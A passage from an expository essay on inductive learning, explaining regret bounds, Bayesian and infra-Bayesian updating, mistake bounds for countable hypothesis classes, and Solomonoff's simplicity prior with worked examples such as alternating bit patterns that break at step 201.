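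Suppose there are T odd bits, and the agent bets on 1 each time until it is √T behind, after which it stops for good. Its regret per bet under EVEN ZEROS is then at most √T / T = 1/√T. Under LEAN, the chance that it ever falls that far behind is at most (0.4 / 0.6) raised to the power √T:

| Odd bits | Stops when behind by | Most it can lose per bet | Chance of stopping if LEAN is true |
|---|---|---|---|
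| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | at most 0.017 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | less than 10⁻¹⁷ |

The regret per bet tends to zero under both hypotheses, so the agent can learn this class without giving either of them a weight.

An agent with weights doesn't need such a rule designed for it. By Gelb's theorem on countable learnable classes, in *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, policies optimal for a non-dogmatic prior learn both hypotheses, whether the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 0.9.

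The proof compares the optimal policies with a family that is already known to learn the class. Choose any small number ε, and consider the average regret, weighted by the prior:

1. The weights sum to 1, so some finite number of hypotheses hold all but ε/2 of the weight. Regret is never above 1, so the remaining hypotheses add at most ε/2 to the average.
2. Once γ is close enough to 1, the learning family has a regret below ε/2 on each of the finitely many hypotheses. Its average regret is then below ε.
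3. The optimal policy has the lowest average regret of all policies, so its average is below ε too.
4. A hypothesis h contributes w(h) × Reg(h) to the average, so the optimal policy's regret on h is below ε / w(h).

In the last step, the weights determine how low the average regret must be to guarantee low regret on a given hypothesis. An average below 0.005 is enough to bring the regret below 0.01 on a hypothesis with a weight of 0.5. For a hypothesis with a weight of 0.001, this argument needs an average below 0.00001. Kosoy mentioned the same factor of 1/w(h) in a comment under Gelb's post. She described a prior over sets as one way to require low regret on most hypotheses while allowing more on the complex ones, which are harder to learn.

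Another commenter there asked how anyone could justify probabilities over hypotheses if the truth is outside the agent's hypothesis space. Kosoy answered that the space probably still contains a coarser description of the truth. EVEN ZEROS is such a description when an uncomputable process sets the odd bits. This is a reasonable hope, but the theorem doesn't establish it. The theorem only helps an agent whose list contains a true hypothesis that guarantees something useful.

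The theorem gives no rate of learning because step 2 requires γ to be close enough to 1 without specifying how close, and the threshold can be different for every hypothesis. Kosoy's later work with Appel and Pathak obtains explicit rates for narrower problems with repeated choices. The theorem also doesn't help with finding the optimal policy, which may take far more computation than an agent has available.

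Above all, the theorem assumes that the class is learnable and doesn't establish which classes are learnable. A reply under the 2020 posts called this question a "big unstudied problem". Keeping the list short doesn't guarantee learnability, since Gelb's example of heaven and hell has only two environments and no agent can learn it.

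## Two coins that land heads 50% and 51% of the time

A commenter on the 2020 posts asked the reader who had described the three environments what "locally distinguishing" between hypotheses meant. The reader gave the example of two coins that land heads 50% and 51% of the time. Every flip gives a little evidence about which coin it is, so an agent that sees enough flips will come to favour the right one, whatever positive weights it started with. E1 and SWITCH, by contrast, can't be told apart before bit 201.

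### How much evidence a flip provides

A head multiplies the odds in favour of the 51% coin by 0.51 / 0.50 = 1.02, and a tail multiplies them by 0.49 / 0.50 = 0.98. A head and a tail together multiply them by 0.9996. After 7,500 heads and 7,500 tails, the odds have been multiplied by 0.9996 raised to the power 7,500, or about 1/20.

The usual measure of this evidence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the true bias is p and the rival's is q, the average evidence per flip against the rival is

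D(p, q) = p ln(p / q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

The unit is the nat, and each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72. For p = 0.5 and q = 0.51, a flip provides about 0.0002 nats. Odds of 20 to 1 take ln 20, or about 3 nats, so the agent needs roughly 15,000 flips. The same calculation for other coins gives:

| Coins | Nats per flip | Flips for expected odds of 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 0.02 | 150 |
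| 50% and 51% | 0.0002 | 15,000 |
| 50% and 50.1% | 0.000002 | 1.5 million |
| 50% and 50.01% | 0.00000002 | 150 million |

Each time the gap shrinks by a factor of 10, the number of flips needed grows by a factor of 100. Poland and Hutter (2006) prove in *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences* that for biases between 25% and 75%, the divergence is between 2 and 8/3 times the square of the gap. The number of flips is therefore roughly ln(odds) / (2 × gap²). Near 0% and 100%, the same gap takes far fewer flips to detect. For example, 300 tails in a row are enough to favor a coin that never lands heads over one that lands heads 1% of the time by odds of 20 to 1.

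Infra-Bayesian updating gives the same numbers if each coin is a hypothesis with one member. The prior only adds a delay. An agent that starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the true coin needs about 35,000 more flips on average to overcome them.

Luck can mislead the agent too. In 15,000 flips of a fair coin, any count above 7,575 heads favours the 51% coin, and this happens about 11% of the time. The agent needs about 54,000 flips to reduce that chance to 1%.

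An agent can decide which coin it has without a prior by limiting the chance of error under each coin. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) compares this method with a Bayesian one that limits the average error under a prior. Up to constant factors, the prior-free method needs as many samples as a Bayesian method whose prior depends on the ratio of the two error limits. So choosing the error limits has much the same effect on the sample size as choosing a prior.

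Pensia and colleagues also show that the effect of a lopsided prior can last. Suppose one coin never lands heads, the other lands heads with a small probability ε, and the tester wants to cut the error to a tenth of α, the prior weight of the less likely coin. If the less likely coin is the one that never lands heads, the tester needs a run of tails long enough to overcome the prior, which takes on the order of ln(1/α) / ε flips. If it is the other coin, a single head proves that it is the one being flipped, and on the order of 1/ε flips are enough.

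### Finite, countable and discrete lists

The reader called the theory's hypotheses discrete, meaning that no two make nearly the same predictions. Poland and Hutter call any countable class discrete.

A grid of biases in steps of 0.01 is discrete in both senses. It has 101 members and a smallest gap of 0.01, so a fixed number of flips is enough to distinguish any pair to a chosen standard. The rational biases are countable but have no smallest gap, since 50.1%, 50.01%, 50.001% and so on get ever closer to 50%. Enough flips can distinguish any two of them, but no fixed number is enough for every pair.

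An agent can nevertheless find a rational bias in the long run. Cover (1973), in *On Determining the Irrationality of the Mean of a Random Variable*, gave a procedure that decides whether a coin's bias belongs to a given countable set and makes only finitely many mistakes with probability 1. *Computability Limits of Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) sets out a version for the rationals:

1. Put all the rational numbers in a numbered list.
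2. After each flip, draw an interval around the observed frequency of heads. The interval shrinks towards zero width, but slowly enough that it eventually always contains the true bias.
3. Guess the earliest number on the list that lies in the interval.

If the true bias is on the list, only finitely many numbers come before it. Once the interval is too narrow to include the one closest to the true bias, the guess is right and stays right. But the agent can't tell when it has made its last mistake.

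Suppose the list orders the fractions from 0 to 1 by denominator. Then 1/2 comes near the start, and 51/100 comes after about 3,000 others. One of these is 26/51, which differs from 51/100 by less than 0.0002. By the rule above, reaching odds of 20 to 1 between 26/51 and 51/100 takes about 39 million flips, although 15,000 are enough to separate 51/100 from 1/2. The procedure assigns no probabilities to the biases, but the order of the list favours some of them over others, as it did in Kosoy's forecaster.

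An agent that only wants good forecasts has an easier task, because confusing two similar coins does little harm. Poland and Hutter cite a theorem by Ray Solomonoff about a Bayesian who averages the predictions of a countable class. If the true bias has prior weight w, then

total expected squared error of all forecasts ≤ ln(1/w)

With equal weights on the 101 grid biases, the limit is about 4.6. An error of one percentage point has a square of 0.0001, so the expected number of flips at which the forecast is off by at least one percentage point is at most about 46,000, however long the agent watches. The bound depends on the weight of the true bias but not on how close the other biases are to it.

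Rivals that are close together do cause trouble for an agent that picks a single bias instead of averaging. The minimum description length method picks the bias with the highest product of prior weight and likelihood. Poland and Hutter consider a fair coin with rivals at 75%, 62.5%, 56.25% and so on, each half as far from 50% as the last, and give all the coins equal weight. Halving the gap divides the squared error by four, but ruling out the closer rival takes about four times as many flips, so each rival adds about the same amount to the total error. With about a million coins, the total is at least 12,000, whereas averaging keeps it below 14. The problem goes away if rivals closer to the truth have sufficiently low weights.

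If every bias from 0 to 1 is a separate hypothesis, the agent can't give each a positive weight. It can instead use a probability density, which assigns weights to intervals. With a uniform density, the bound on the total squared error grows with the logarithm of the number of flips.

Alternatively, the agent can use a bound that holds for every bias. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed frequency after n flips differs from the true bias by at least d with probability at most 2 exp(−2nd²). About 106,000 flips are therefore enough to estimate any bias to within half a percentage point with 99% probability. This method uses no prior, and regret bounds for a whole class of infra-Bayesian hypotheses use the same idea.

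### The interval as a single hypothesis

An agent could also have a single hypothesis which says that the probability of heads is between 50% and 51%. Appel's comment about an adversary who chooses a coin's bias once, or chooses a new one for every flip, suggests two versions:

- FIXED contains every coin with a bias in that range that never changes.
- CHANGING contains every environment in which each flip has a probability of heads in that range, whatever came before.

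Suppose the agent has seen 509,000 heads in a million flips, and would have received a reward of 1 after any other record. Under FIXED, a ticket that pays 1 if the next flip is heads is now worth about 0.509. Under CHANGING, it is still worth 0.5, because one of the environments that fit the record best lowers the probability of heads to 50% for the next flip. No record can narrow CHANGING's range for the next flip, but some records are evidence against CHANGING as a whole. For example, 480,000 heads would be 40 standard deviations below the lowest expected count.

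Even under FIXED, an agent can have low regret without learning the bias. Suppose it can buy or sell tickets on heads at 0.505, or decline. If the bias is exactly 50.5%, no strategy has a positive expected gain. FIXED includes this coin, so the best worst-case gain is 0. An agent that always declines therefore has no regret under FIXED, even if the coin lands heads 51% of the time.

If the set contains only the 50% and 51% coins, the guarantee does depend on whether the bias is fixed or can change. With a fixed bias, the agent can watch 100,000 flips, decide which coin better fits the record, and then either buy on all of the next 900,000 flips or sell on all of them. The chance that it picks the wrong side is less than 0.1%, so it can expect to gain about 0.0045 per flip over the whole million. If the bias can switch between the two values at every flip, the agent can't guarantee an expected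 gain above 0. To make an agent learn the bias within the interval, a designer can list different biases as separate hypotheses and require low regret on each.

### Frequencies that never settle

A changing bias also matters for how probability is defined. Frequentists define the probability of heads as the limit of its frequency, but Kosoy pointed out in a comment that a real sequence of experiments may have no such limit, because no two experiments are truly identical. She suggested that infra-Bayesianism arguably solves this by replacing the limit with the convex hull of all the limit points. For a coin, this is the smallest interval that contains every value the frequency keeps coming arbitrarily close to.

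Peter Walley and Terrence Fine developed a frequentist theory of this kind in 1982. As *Statistical inference with belief functions* (2026) explains, they estimated the lower probability of an event by its lowest running frequency over a recent stretch of trials. The stretch starts later as the record grows.

In Gelb's sequence of runs that double in length, the frequency of heads keeps moving between about 1/3 and 2/3. If the stretch covers the last three quarters of the record, the estimated lower probability of heads stays close to 1/3.

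This interval describes the long-run frequencies of heads but, unlike CHANGING, doesn't limit the probability of heads on each flip. An agent that buys a ticket on heads at 0.3 before every flip gains in the long run, because at least about a third of the tickets pay. But an agent that buys tickets only during the runs of tails loses money on every ticket.

### Possibilities instead of probabilities

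Another way to compare the coins uses numbers that don't have to sum to 1. A possibility function gives each hypothesis a number from 0 to 1, and the highest number must be 1. (With infinitely many hypotheses, the numbers may only approach 1.) A higher number means that the hypothesis is more compatible with what the agent knows. Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif (2026), in *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules*, argue for this update:

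new possibility of h = old possibility of h × P(D | h) / [the highest such product over all hypotheses]

Suppose both coins start with a possibility of 1. If 7,500 of 15,000 flips land heads, the 50% coin ends at 1 and the 51% coin at 0.05. If 7,650 land heads instead, the two values are swapped. So the method separates the two coins as fast as Bayes' rule does.

It also works for a continuum of biases, without needing a density. The agent can start with a possibility of 1 for every bias, which Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif treat as total ignorance. After 7,500 heads in 15,000 flips, only biases between about 49% and 51% have a possibility of at least 0.05. The agent can learn from this kind of total ignorance, unlike the infra-Bayesian kind, because every hypothesis is a coin with a fixed bias.

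Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif derive the rule in two ways. One requires that the update neither lose nor create information at any hypothesis, where a possibility x carries −ln x units of information. The other starts from axioms, one of which is that updating on two observations in turn gives the same result as updating on both together. The axioms don't determine w, the power to which the agent raises the likelihood. With w = 1/2, the 51% coin would have a possibility of about 0.22 instead of 0.05. The natural choice is w = 1 when the hypotheses give real probabilities for the data, as they do here. When the evidence is only a score for how badly each hypothesis fits, the data can't determine w.

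A possibility of 0.05 is not a 5% probability of being true. *No-prior Bayes reIMagined* (Martin, 2025) also starts from possibilities when there is no prior information, but its construction gives exactly valid statements of uncertainty. It then approximates the result with an ordinary probability distribution.

The possibilistic rule is a special case of the infra-Bayesian update with g = 1. We can represent a coin with possibility x by a weighted pair whose measure is x times the coin's distribution and whose off-history value is 1 − x. If the coin gave the record probability L, the first two steps of the update change the total measure to xL and the off-history value to 1 − xL. The last two steps then divide every xL by the largest one, which is the possibilistic rule. In a related comment, Kosoy described some infradistributions as fuzzy sets, to which a distribution can belong partially.

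The possibilistic rule doesn't break the tie between E1 and SWITCH either. Both gave the 200-bit record probability 1, so if both start with possibility 1, both products are 1. One of the axioms requires that evidence which fits every hypothesis equally well leave the possibilities unchanged. If SWITCH starts at 0.5, it is still at 0.5 after 200 bits. An agent that uses possibilities therefore favours E1 after 200 bits only if its designer gave SWITCH a lower possibility at the start.

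## One pattern and its copies that break off later

Any countable class of hypotheses can be enlarged by adding every version that starts with a finite string of fixed observations and then continues as one of the original hypotheses. The larger class is still countable, because a single list can include every pair of a string and a hypothesis. But after any record of observations, however long, it contains every original hypothesis with exactly that record in front of it, so a full copy of the original class always fits the observations perfectly. The reader who took the theory's hypotheses to be discrete soon asked whether such a class is still discrete, and whether it allows any meaningful inference.

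The problem already arises with E1, the pattern that alternates between 1 and 0 forever. BREAK n is the copy that follows E1 up to step n − 1 and gives the opposite bit from step n on. Each copy is a finite string followed by E1 from its beginning. SWITCH, for example, is BREAK 201, which has 200 alternating bits, then a 0, then E1 from the beginning. 200 matching steps leave E1, BREAK 201, BREAK 202 and all the later copies. From then on, these are related to one another exactly as E1, BREAK 1, BREAK 2 and so on were at the start.

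### Whether the class is discrete

The answer depends on how we measure the distance between two environments. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. E1 gives probability 1 to the event that the bits alternate forever, and BREAK n gives it probability 0, so the distance between them is 1, the maximum, however large n is. Any two different deterministic sequences are also at distance 1, so E1 and its copies form a discrete class under total variation distance.

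Kosoy and Appel instead use the weak topology, in which distributions converge to μ if the expected value of every bounded continuous function converges to its expected value under μ. A function of an infinite sequence is continuous if a long enough beginning of the sequence determines its value to any accuracy we like. Total discounted reward is continuous, but a function that equals 1 if the pattern ever breaks and 0 otherwise is not, because no finite run of matching bits rules out a later break.

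The Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric measures distances in the weak topology. If each further step of agreement halves the distance, as in Kosoy's 2017 example, E1 and BREAK n are 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ apart:

| Copy | Weak distance from E1 | Total variation distance from E1 |
|---|---|---|
| BREAK 1 | 1 | 1 |
| BREAK 11 | 0.001 | 1 |
| BREAK 201 | 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ | 1 |

The copies come arbitrarily close to E1, so the class is not discrete in the weak topology.

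Kosoy and Appel chose this topology because they want the theory to work when no hypothesis is exactly right. Weak convergence only requires hypotheses that stay accurate for longer and longer, whereas convergence in total variation requires a perfect match somewhere in the hypothesis space. Kosoy and Appel compare this to discounting the distant future. The weak topology also has the technical benefit of making the space of all distributions over histories compact, which means that every infinite sequence of distributions has a subsequence that converges. In total variation, the copies of E1 are all at distance 1 from each other, so no subsequence of them converges.

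The choice of topology also limits which hypotheses an agent can have. A credal set has to be closed, so a set that contains BREAK n for every n must also contain E1. An agent therefore can't hypothesize that the pattern will break but leave the time completely open. With discounted rewards, adding E1 to the set doesn't change any worst case, because the late copies already have almost the same value as E1.

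Weak distance doesn't help with the tie at bit 201. E1 and BREAK 201 are extremely close at the start, but after 200 matching steps they differ on the next observation, and their continuations are at distance 1.

### Why E1 gains while the ratios stay fixed

Inference is possible all the same. Let E1 and each of its copies be separate hypotheses with one member. Give E1 a weight of 1/2 and BREAK n a weight of 1/(2n(n + 1)). Since 1/(n(n + 1)) equals 1/n − 1/(n + 1), the copies that break after step N have a total weight of 1/(2(N + 1)), and all the copies together have 1/2. After N matching steps, only E1 and the copies that break later are left. The mixture theorem is just Bayes' rule here, and it gives

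weight of E1 = (1/2) / [1/2 + 1/(2(N + 1))] = (N + 1) / (N + 2)

| Matching steps | Weight of E1 | Weight of BREAK 201 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.0000123 | 40,602 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.0000164 | 40,602 |
| 10 | 0.917 | 0.0000226 | 40,602 |
| 200 | 0.995 | 0.0000245 | 40,602 |

After 200 steps, E1 has a weight of 201/202. The 200 copies that have been ruled out lost their weight to E1 and the surviving copies. Each of these has nearly doubled in weight by the same factor, so the ratio of E1 to each surviving copy hasn't changed. The agent now gives a probability of 1 in 202 to the pattern ever breaking, and 1 in 40,804 to a break at the next step.

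Other weights would also work, as long as E1's weight is positive and all the weights sum to 1. As in Gelb's proof, a finite number of copies then hold all but a small amount ε of the copies' total weight. If E1 is true, the record eventually rules out all of these copies. From then on, the remaining copies' original weights add up to at most ε, so if E1 started with weight w, its share is at least w / (w + ε), which tends to 1 as ε shrinks to 0.

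An agent that treats every break time as equally likely can't give each one a positive probability, because infinitely many equal positive probabilities have an infinite sum. The statistician Bruno de Finetti allowed each probability to be 0. *Beyond Finite Additivity* discusses his example of a lottery with infinitely many tickets, each with probability 0, although one has to win. An opponent can exploit these probabilities only by betting on every ticket at once, and de Finetti required coherence only for finite collections of bets.

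Suppose the agent treats the break time as such a lottery and gives the copies a total weight of 1/2. Refuting the first 200 copies then removes no weight, so E1 stays at 1/2, and would stay there after a million matching steps. Juhl and Kelly (1994) showed in *Realism, Convergence, and Additivity* that coherent probabilities of this kind allow scepticism about induction.

De Finetti's lottery violates countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many separate events add up in the usual way. Kelly thinks philosophers should examine this rule closely, because it makes an agent expect any counterexample to a general law to appear within some finite period rather than after it. The weights above have this bias, with 99% of the weight on the copies going to breaks in the first 99 steps. Kosoy and Appel's prior over hypotheses has it too, since it is an ordinary probability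 distribution over a list.

### Copies that fit a random record

The reader's larger class can also contain copies of hypotheses that involve chance. Suppose the data come from flipping a fair coin. After 20 flips, the fair-coin hypothesis assigns the observed sequence a probability of about one in a million, while a copy that starts with exactly those 20 flips assigns it probability 1.

This copy doesn't overwhelm the coin hypothesis, because there are about a million 20-bit strings and their copies have to share the available weight. If the coin has a weight of 0.5 and the copies with 20-bit openings share 0.01 equally, the coin is still ahead of the matching copy by 50 to 1 after 20 flips. If the shares are unequal, a lucky record could put a copy ahead, but the matching copy's odds against the coin, averaged over all the records the coin might produce, would still be 0.01 / 0.5, or 1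 to 50. The total weight on openings of a given length also has to tend to zero as the length grows.

Copies with shorter openings can also survive. One that starts with the first three flips of the record and then becomes a fair coin makes the same predictions as the coin hypothesis from the fourth flip on, so no later flip can distinguish them. For this reason, *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* studies whether an agent's forecasts converge to the truth rather than whether its weights concentrate on the true hypothesis.

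When the truth is on the agent's list, a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 implies this convergence, even in total variation. In the example of E1, the distance after N matching steps is 1 / (N + 2), which is the probability the agent still gives to a later break.

The guarantee can fail if the agent adds hypotheses after seeing the data. Suppose an agent has seen 20 flips of a fair coin, and someone then proposes that those 20 results were certain and that the next will be 0. With a prior weight of 0.001, the new hypothesis is about 1,000 times as probable as the fair coin. A 1 on the next flip would refute it, but someone could later propose another of the same kind. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* proves that such a stream of proposals can keep the forecasts from ever settling, even if the true hypothesis is there from the start and the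 new hypotheses share a limited total prior weight.

An agent that fixes its class in advance avoids this problem, though its prior still affects which sequences can mislead it. The same paper constructs a countable class containing a fair coin. For any infinite sequence of flips, there is a prior that puts half its weight on the coin and positive weight on every other member of the class, yet gives forecasts for that sequence that are wrong by about a quarter or more infinitely often. Under any one prior, the coin has probability 0 of producing such a sequence.

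### A prior that favours the wrong copy

Now suppose E1 has a weight of 0.001 and BREAK 201 has a weight of 0.4. The other copies share the remaining 0.599 in proportion to 1/(n(n + 1)). The agent predicts by weighted majority, choosing the bit with more total weight behind it. An infra-Bayesian agent does the same if each hypothesis has one member and every correct prediction earns 1.

If E1 is true, the agent predicts the first 200 bits correctly. At step 201, BREAK 201 has weight 0.4, while E1 and all the later copies together have about 0.004, so the agent wrongly predicts a 0. The observed 1 refutes BREAK 201, which raises E1's share from about 0.0025 to 0.25. The agent makes no more errors, because no later copy has enough weight to outweigh E1. E1's share passes one half after about 600 steps.

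Hutter (2011), in *Universal Learning Theory*, gives a general limit on such errors for deterministic hypotheses. When a weighted majority of the hypotheses is wrong about a bit, that bit refutes at least half of the weight that was left. The total starts at 1 and can't fall below the weight w of the true hypothesis, so

number of errors ≤ log₂(1/w)

For w = 0.001, the logarithm is 9.97, so the agent makes at most nine errors. To cause all nine, a prior would have to give each of nine wrong copies at least half of the weight remaining when that copy breaks off.

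*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a similar bound for an agent that forecasts probabilities. The total probability that the agent gives to wrong observations is at most ln(1/w). With a weight w of 1/2 on E1, as in the earlier prior, the agent gives the wrong bit a probability of 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16 and so on. These add up to about 0.645, which is below the limit of ln 2, or about 0.693.

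Such bounds don't determine when the errors will happen. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) points out that they give no guarantee for the next observation after a fixed number of observations. If the weight of 0.4 were on BREAK 1,000,001, the agent would be right a million times before making its error.

Partial regularities need a slightly different argument, because some hypotheses make no prediction at some steps. A method from *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) can be adapted to them. There, a generator has to produce new members of an unknown set while an adversary reveals other members one by one. The generator isn't told whether its own outputs belong to the set. After each revealed member, it discards every candidate set that lacks that member and doubles the weight of each remaining candidate that lacks the generator's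 latest output. The true set therefore doubles in weight with every error while the total weight stays bounded, so the number of errors is again bounded by a logarithm.

The idea applies to EVEN ZEROS if only the hypotheses that make a prediction at a given step vote at that step. After a wrong vote, the rule discards the hypotheses that predicted wrongly and doubles the weights of those that predicted correctly. The discarded weight is at least as large as the added weight, so the total never rises above 1. If EVEN ZEROS is true and starts with weight 0.001, the vote is wrong at no more than 9 even steps, whatever happens at the odd ones. Unlike the infra-Bayesian update, this voting rule does not use off-history rewards.

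### An ordered list instead of weights

An agent can also use an ordered list of hypotheses instead of weights. The computer scientist E. Mark Gold described such a method in 1967, and *On the Learnability of Physical Concepts* (2022) calls it "guessing by enumeration". The agent always predicts with the first hypothesis on the list that fits everything it has seen. Each error rules out at least the hypothesis in use, so if the true hypothesis is in position m, the agent makes at most m − 1 errors.

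If E1 is true and at the top of the list, the agent makes no errors. If BREAK 1 to BREAK 999 come before it, in that order, the agent is wrong at each of the first 999 steps. Hutter's weighted majority makes far fewer errors in the worst case. If the hypothesis in position m has weight 1/(m(m + 1)), the method makes at most 19 errors when the true hypothesis is in position 1,000.

Every position on a list has only finitely many others before it. Like weights that sum to 1, this guarantees that the agent will eventually get past every rival listed before the truth. If E1 could come after all of its copies, the agent would move from one copy to the next and be wrong at every step.

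No order is best for every possible truth. Suppose another method settles on BREAK 201 sooner than Gold's does. At that moment, Gold's method is still using an earlier hypothesis on its list that fits the record equally well. If that hypothesis were true, the other method would have the wrong answer.

A generator that makes fewer errors may also make its last one later. For infinite lists of sets, Kleinberg and colleagues prove that any generator that matches a previous guarantee on the time of the last error must make a number of errors proportional to the true set's position in the list. Their own method reduces this number to about the logarithm of the position, but its last error may come later.

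Gold's method has a further weakness when the hypotheses are sets of environments, because a true but vague hypothesis can block a more precise one. If EVEN ZEROS comes before E1 on the list and E1 is true, no observation refutes EVEN ZEROS, so the agent keeps using it and never gets to E1's predictions for the odd bits. Gold found a similar obstacle for a learner that must identify a language from only sentences belonging to it. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) describes his results as drastically negative, because the learner fails for essentially any interesting collection that includes an infinite language, even though the collection is countable. Weighted hypotheses avoid the difficulty with EVEN ZEROS, because the agent can use EVEN ZEROS and E1 at the same time.

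### What a countable class provides

An agent predicting a deterministic sequence of bits can be sure of making only finitely many errors exactly when the class of possible sequences is countable. Gold's method shows that countability is enough. It is also necessary. Suppose a fixed prediction rule makes finitely many errors on every sequence in a class. Anyone who knows the rule and the steps at which it was wrong can reconstruct the whole sequence. There are only countably many finite lists of steps, so the class is countable.

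Some uncountable classes are learnable when the agent has to label inputs instead of predicting a fixed sequence. For example, suppose a hidden rule gives the label 1 to one unknown real number and 0 to all others. An agent that predicts 0 until it sees the exception makes at most one error. A class is called online learnable if a single limit on the number of errors holds for every hypothesis in it. Lu (2023) proves in *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* that an agent can keep its errors within a limit that depends only on the true hypothesis exactly when the class is a countable union of online learnable classes.

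If the number of errors may also depend on which inputs appear and when, the condition takes the form of an order. Lu (2026), in *An Order-Theoretic Characterization of Consistent Inductive Inference*, orders finite sets of labelled observations, not hypotheses. The learner bases its predictions on whichever subset of its observations comes earliest in the order. Finitely many errors are possible exactly when some order meets two conditions:

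- Records that contradict each other never have the same earliest subset.
- For any one true hypothesis, there is no endless series of records, each earlier in the order than the last.

Every error moves the learner to an earlier subset, so the errors have to stop. Lu developed the proof with OpenAI's GPT models and provides a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

E1 and its copies satisfy these conditions even if the agent sees the steps out of order. The agent bases its predictions on the earliest step it has seen that differs from E1, or on the empty set if it has seen none. It predicts E1's bits before that step and the opposite bits from that step on. Each error reveals an earlier difference, and there are only finitely many earlier steps.

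None of these results determines a particular prior or order. Any list of a countable class yields a non-dogmatic prior, for instance by giving position m a weight of 1/(m(m + 1)), but the same class can be listed in infinitely many orders. Countability therefore allows priors that favour E1 and priors that favour BREAK 201, and choosing between them requires something else, such as a preference for simpler hypotheses.

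## A prior that favours simple hypotheses

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that gives simpler hypotheses more weight. He measured simplicity by the length of computer programs. Choose a programming language whose programs are strings of 0s and 1s. If the shortest program for a hypothesis has L bits, the weight of the hypothesis is about

2^(−L)

This is the probability of writing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. A 12-bit program has a weight of 1/4,096, and every extra bit halves it. No program may be the beginning of another. Without this rule, the 2ⁿ strings of n bits would have a total weight of 1 for every n, and the sum over all lengths would be infinite. The formula is approximate because Solomonoff also counted longer programs that make the same predictions.

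### A 12-bit pattern and a 20-bit rival

Suppose E1's shortest program has 12 bits and SWITCH's has 20. SWITCH needs a longer program because it has to include the step at which the pattern breaks, and the number 201 has eight binary digits. Real programs would be longer, but only the difference matters:

2^(−12) / 2^(−20) = 2⁸ = 256

Both hypotheses assigned probability 1 to the 200-bit record, so the ratio is still 256 to 1 after 200 steps. If there are no other hypotheses, the agent gives E1's bit a probability of 256/257, or about 0.996, at step 201. The reader of the 2020 posts expected this preference, which comes entirely from the prior.

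A later break can get more weight than an earlier one. A program can produce the number one trillion from a short expression, but it has to spell out 734,918,265,403 digit by digit, so a break at step one trillion gets more weight.

The weights also limit how badly the agent can do. Let the loss on each bit be −log₂ of the probability the agent gave that bit. Sterkenburg (2026) shows in *Solomonoff Induction* that on any sequence, the agent's total loss exceeds that of a hypothesis with weight w by at most log₂(1/w). With Solomonoff's weights, log₂(1/w) is the length of the hypothesis's program. The agent's total loss is at most 12 if E1 is true and at most 20 if SWITCH is true, however long the sequence continues.

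### Changing the programming language

Someone could design a language in which SWITCH has the 12-bit program and E1 has the 20-bit one. The ratio would then be 1 to 256, and the agent would expect the pattern to break at step 201. The first 200 bits can't correct this, because both hypotheses fit them perfectly.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman published a version of this problem in 1955. He called an object "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the same evidence seems to support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". A speaker who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green", so we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date.

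The same trick works on the bits. Let *a* mean 1 up to step 200 and 0 afterwards, and let *b* mean the opposite. In these symbols, SWITCH is the pattern *a*, *b*, *a*, *b* forever, and E1 is the sequence that changes pattern at step 201.

The usual defence of Solomonoff's prior is that the choice of language makes only a limited difference. Any general-purpose language can run programs written in another through a translator program of fixed length. If the translator is 1,000 bits long, no hypothesis needs more than 1,000 extra bits in the new language. However, that still allows the weights to change by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. A factor of 65,536 is enough to turn odds of 256 to 1 into 1 to 256. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) cites a result by Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter that any policy can count as optimal under some choice of language.

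*Realism about the external world* (2026) answers that the theory predicts only what holds for every universal machine (the formal counterpart of a general-purpose language). For example, after a long enough run of 1s, every version of the prior makes another 1 almost certain. This position is consistent, but it doesn't answer the reader's question, because different versions give different forecasts for bit 201, even though all of them come to expect E1's pattern if E1 is true.

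Another idea is to average the priors from different languages. With weights of 3/4 on the first language and 1/4 on the second, E1 is favoured over SWITCH by about 3 to 1, but with equal weights the two are tied. Young proves that an average of Solomonoff priors is itself a Solomonoff prior for some machine, so averaging only replaces the choice of language with a choice of weights.

Averaging lets the agent learn a language from other data. Suppose several sequences share the same unknown language, and each is E1 or SWITCH with probabilities proportional to that language's weights. The agent starts with equal weights on the two languages. If one earlier sequence followed E1 past step 200, the odds on the first language rise to 256 to 1. In a new sequence that has alternated for 200 steps, the odds then favour E1 over SWITCH by 128 to 1. This works only if the agent has seen a case where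 the two hypotheses made different predictions, and if it assumes that the new sequence has the same kind of source.

### Why a computable agent can't use the prior

To calculate Solomonoff's weights exactly, an agent would have to know what every program will eventually print. Some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general method can identify all of them. The agent can run more and more programs for longer and longer, and the total weight of those that have printed the observed data will rise towards the right value. But a forecast is the ratio of two such totals, so its approximations can move up or down, and the agent never knows how close they are to the correct forecast.

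Kosoy discussed this problem in a comment on the 2020 posts. People often justify Solomonoff's prior by saying that we live in a simple universe. But a simple universe can't contain an agent that uses this prior, because the prior is uncomputable. It might contain an agent with a bounded version, which considers only programs that are short and run quickly. Justifying that version requires assuming that the universe is both simple and easy to compute, which Kosoy considers false. Simple things can be very hard to compute. For example, a short program could find perfect play in Go by searching every possible game, but no computer could finish running it.

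On AXRP, Kosoy called the assumption that the world takes little computation to model a "dogmatic belief". A Bayesian agent gives this assumption probability 1 because all of the agent's hypotheses take little computation, and no evidence can change that probability.

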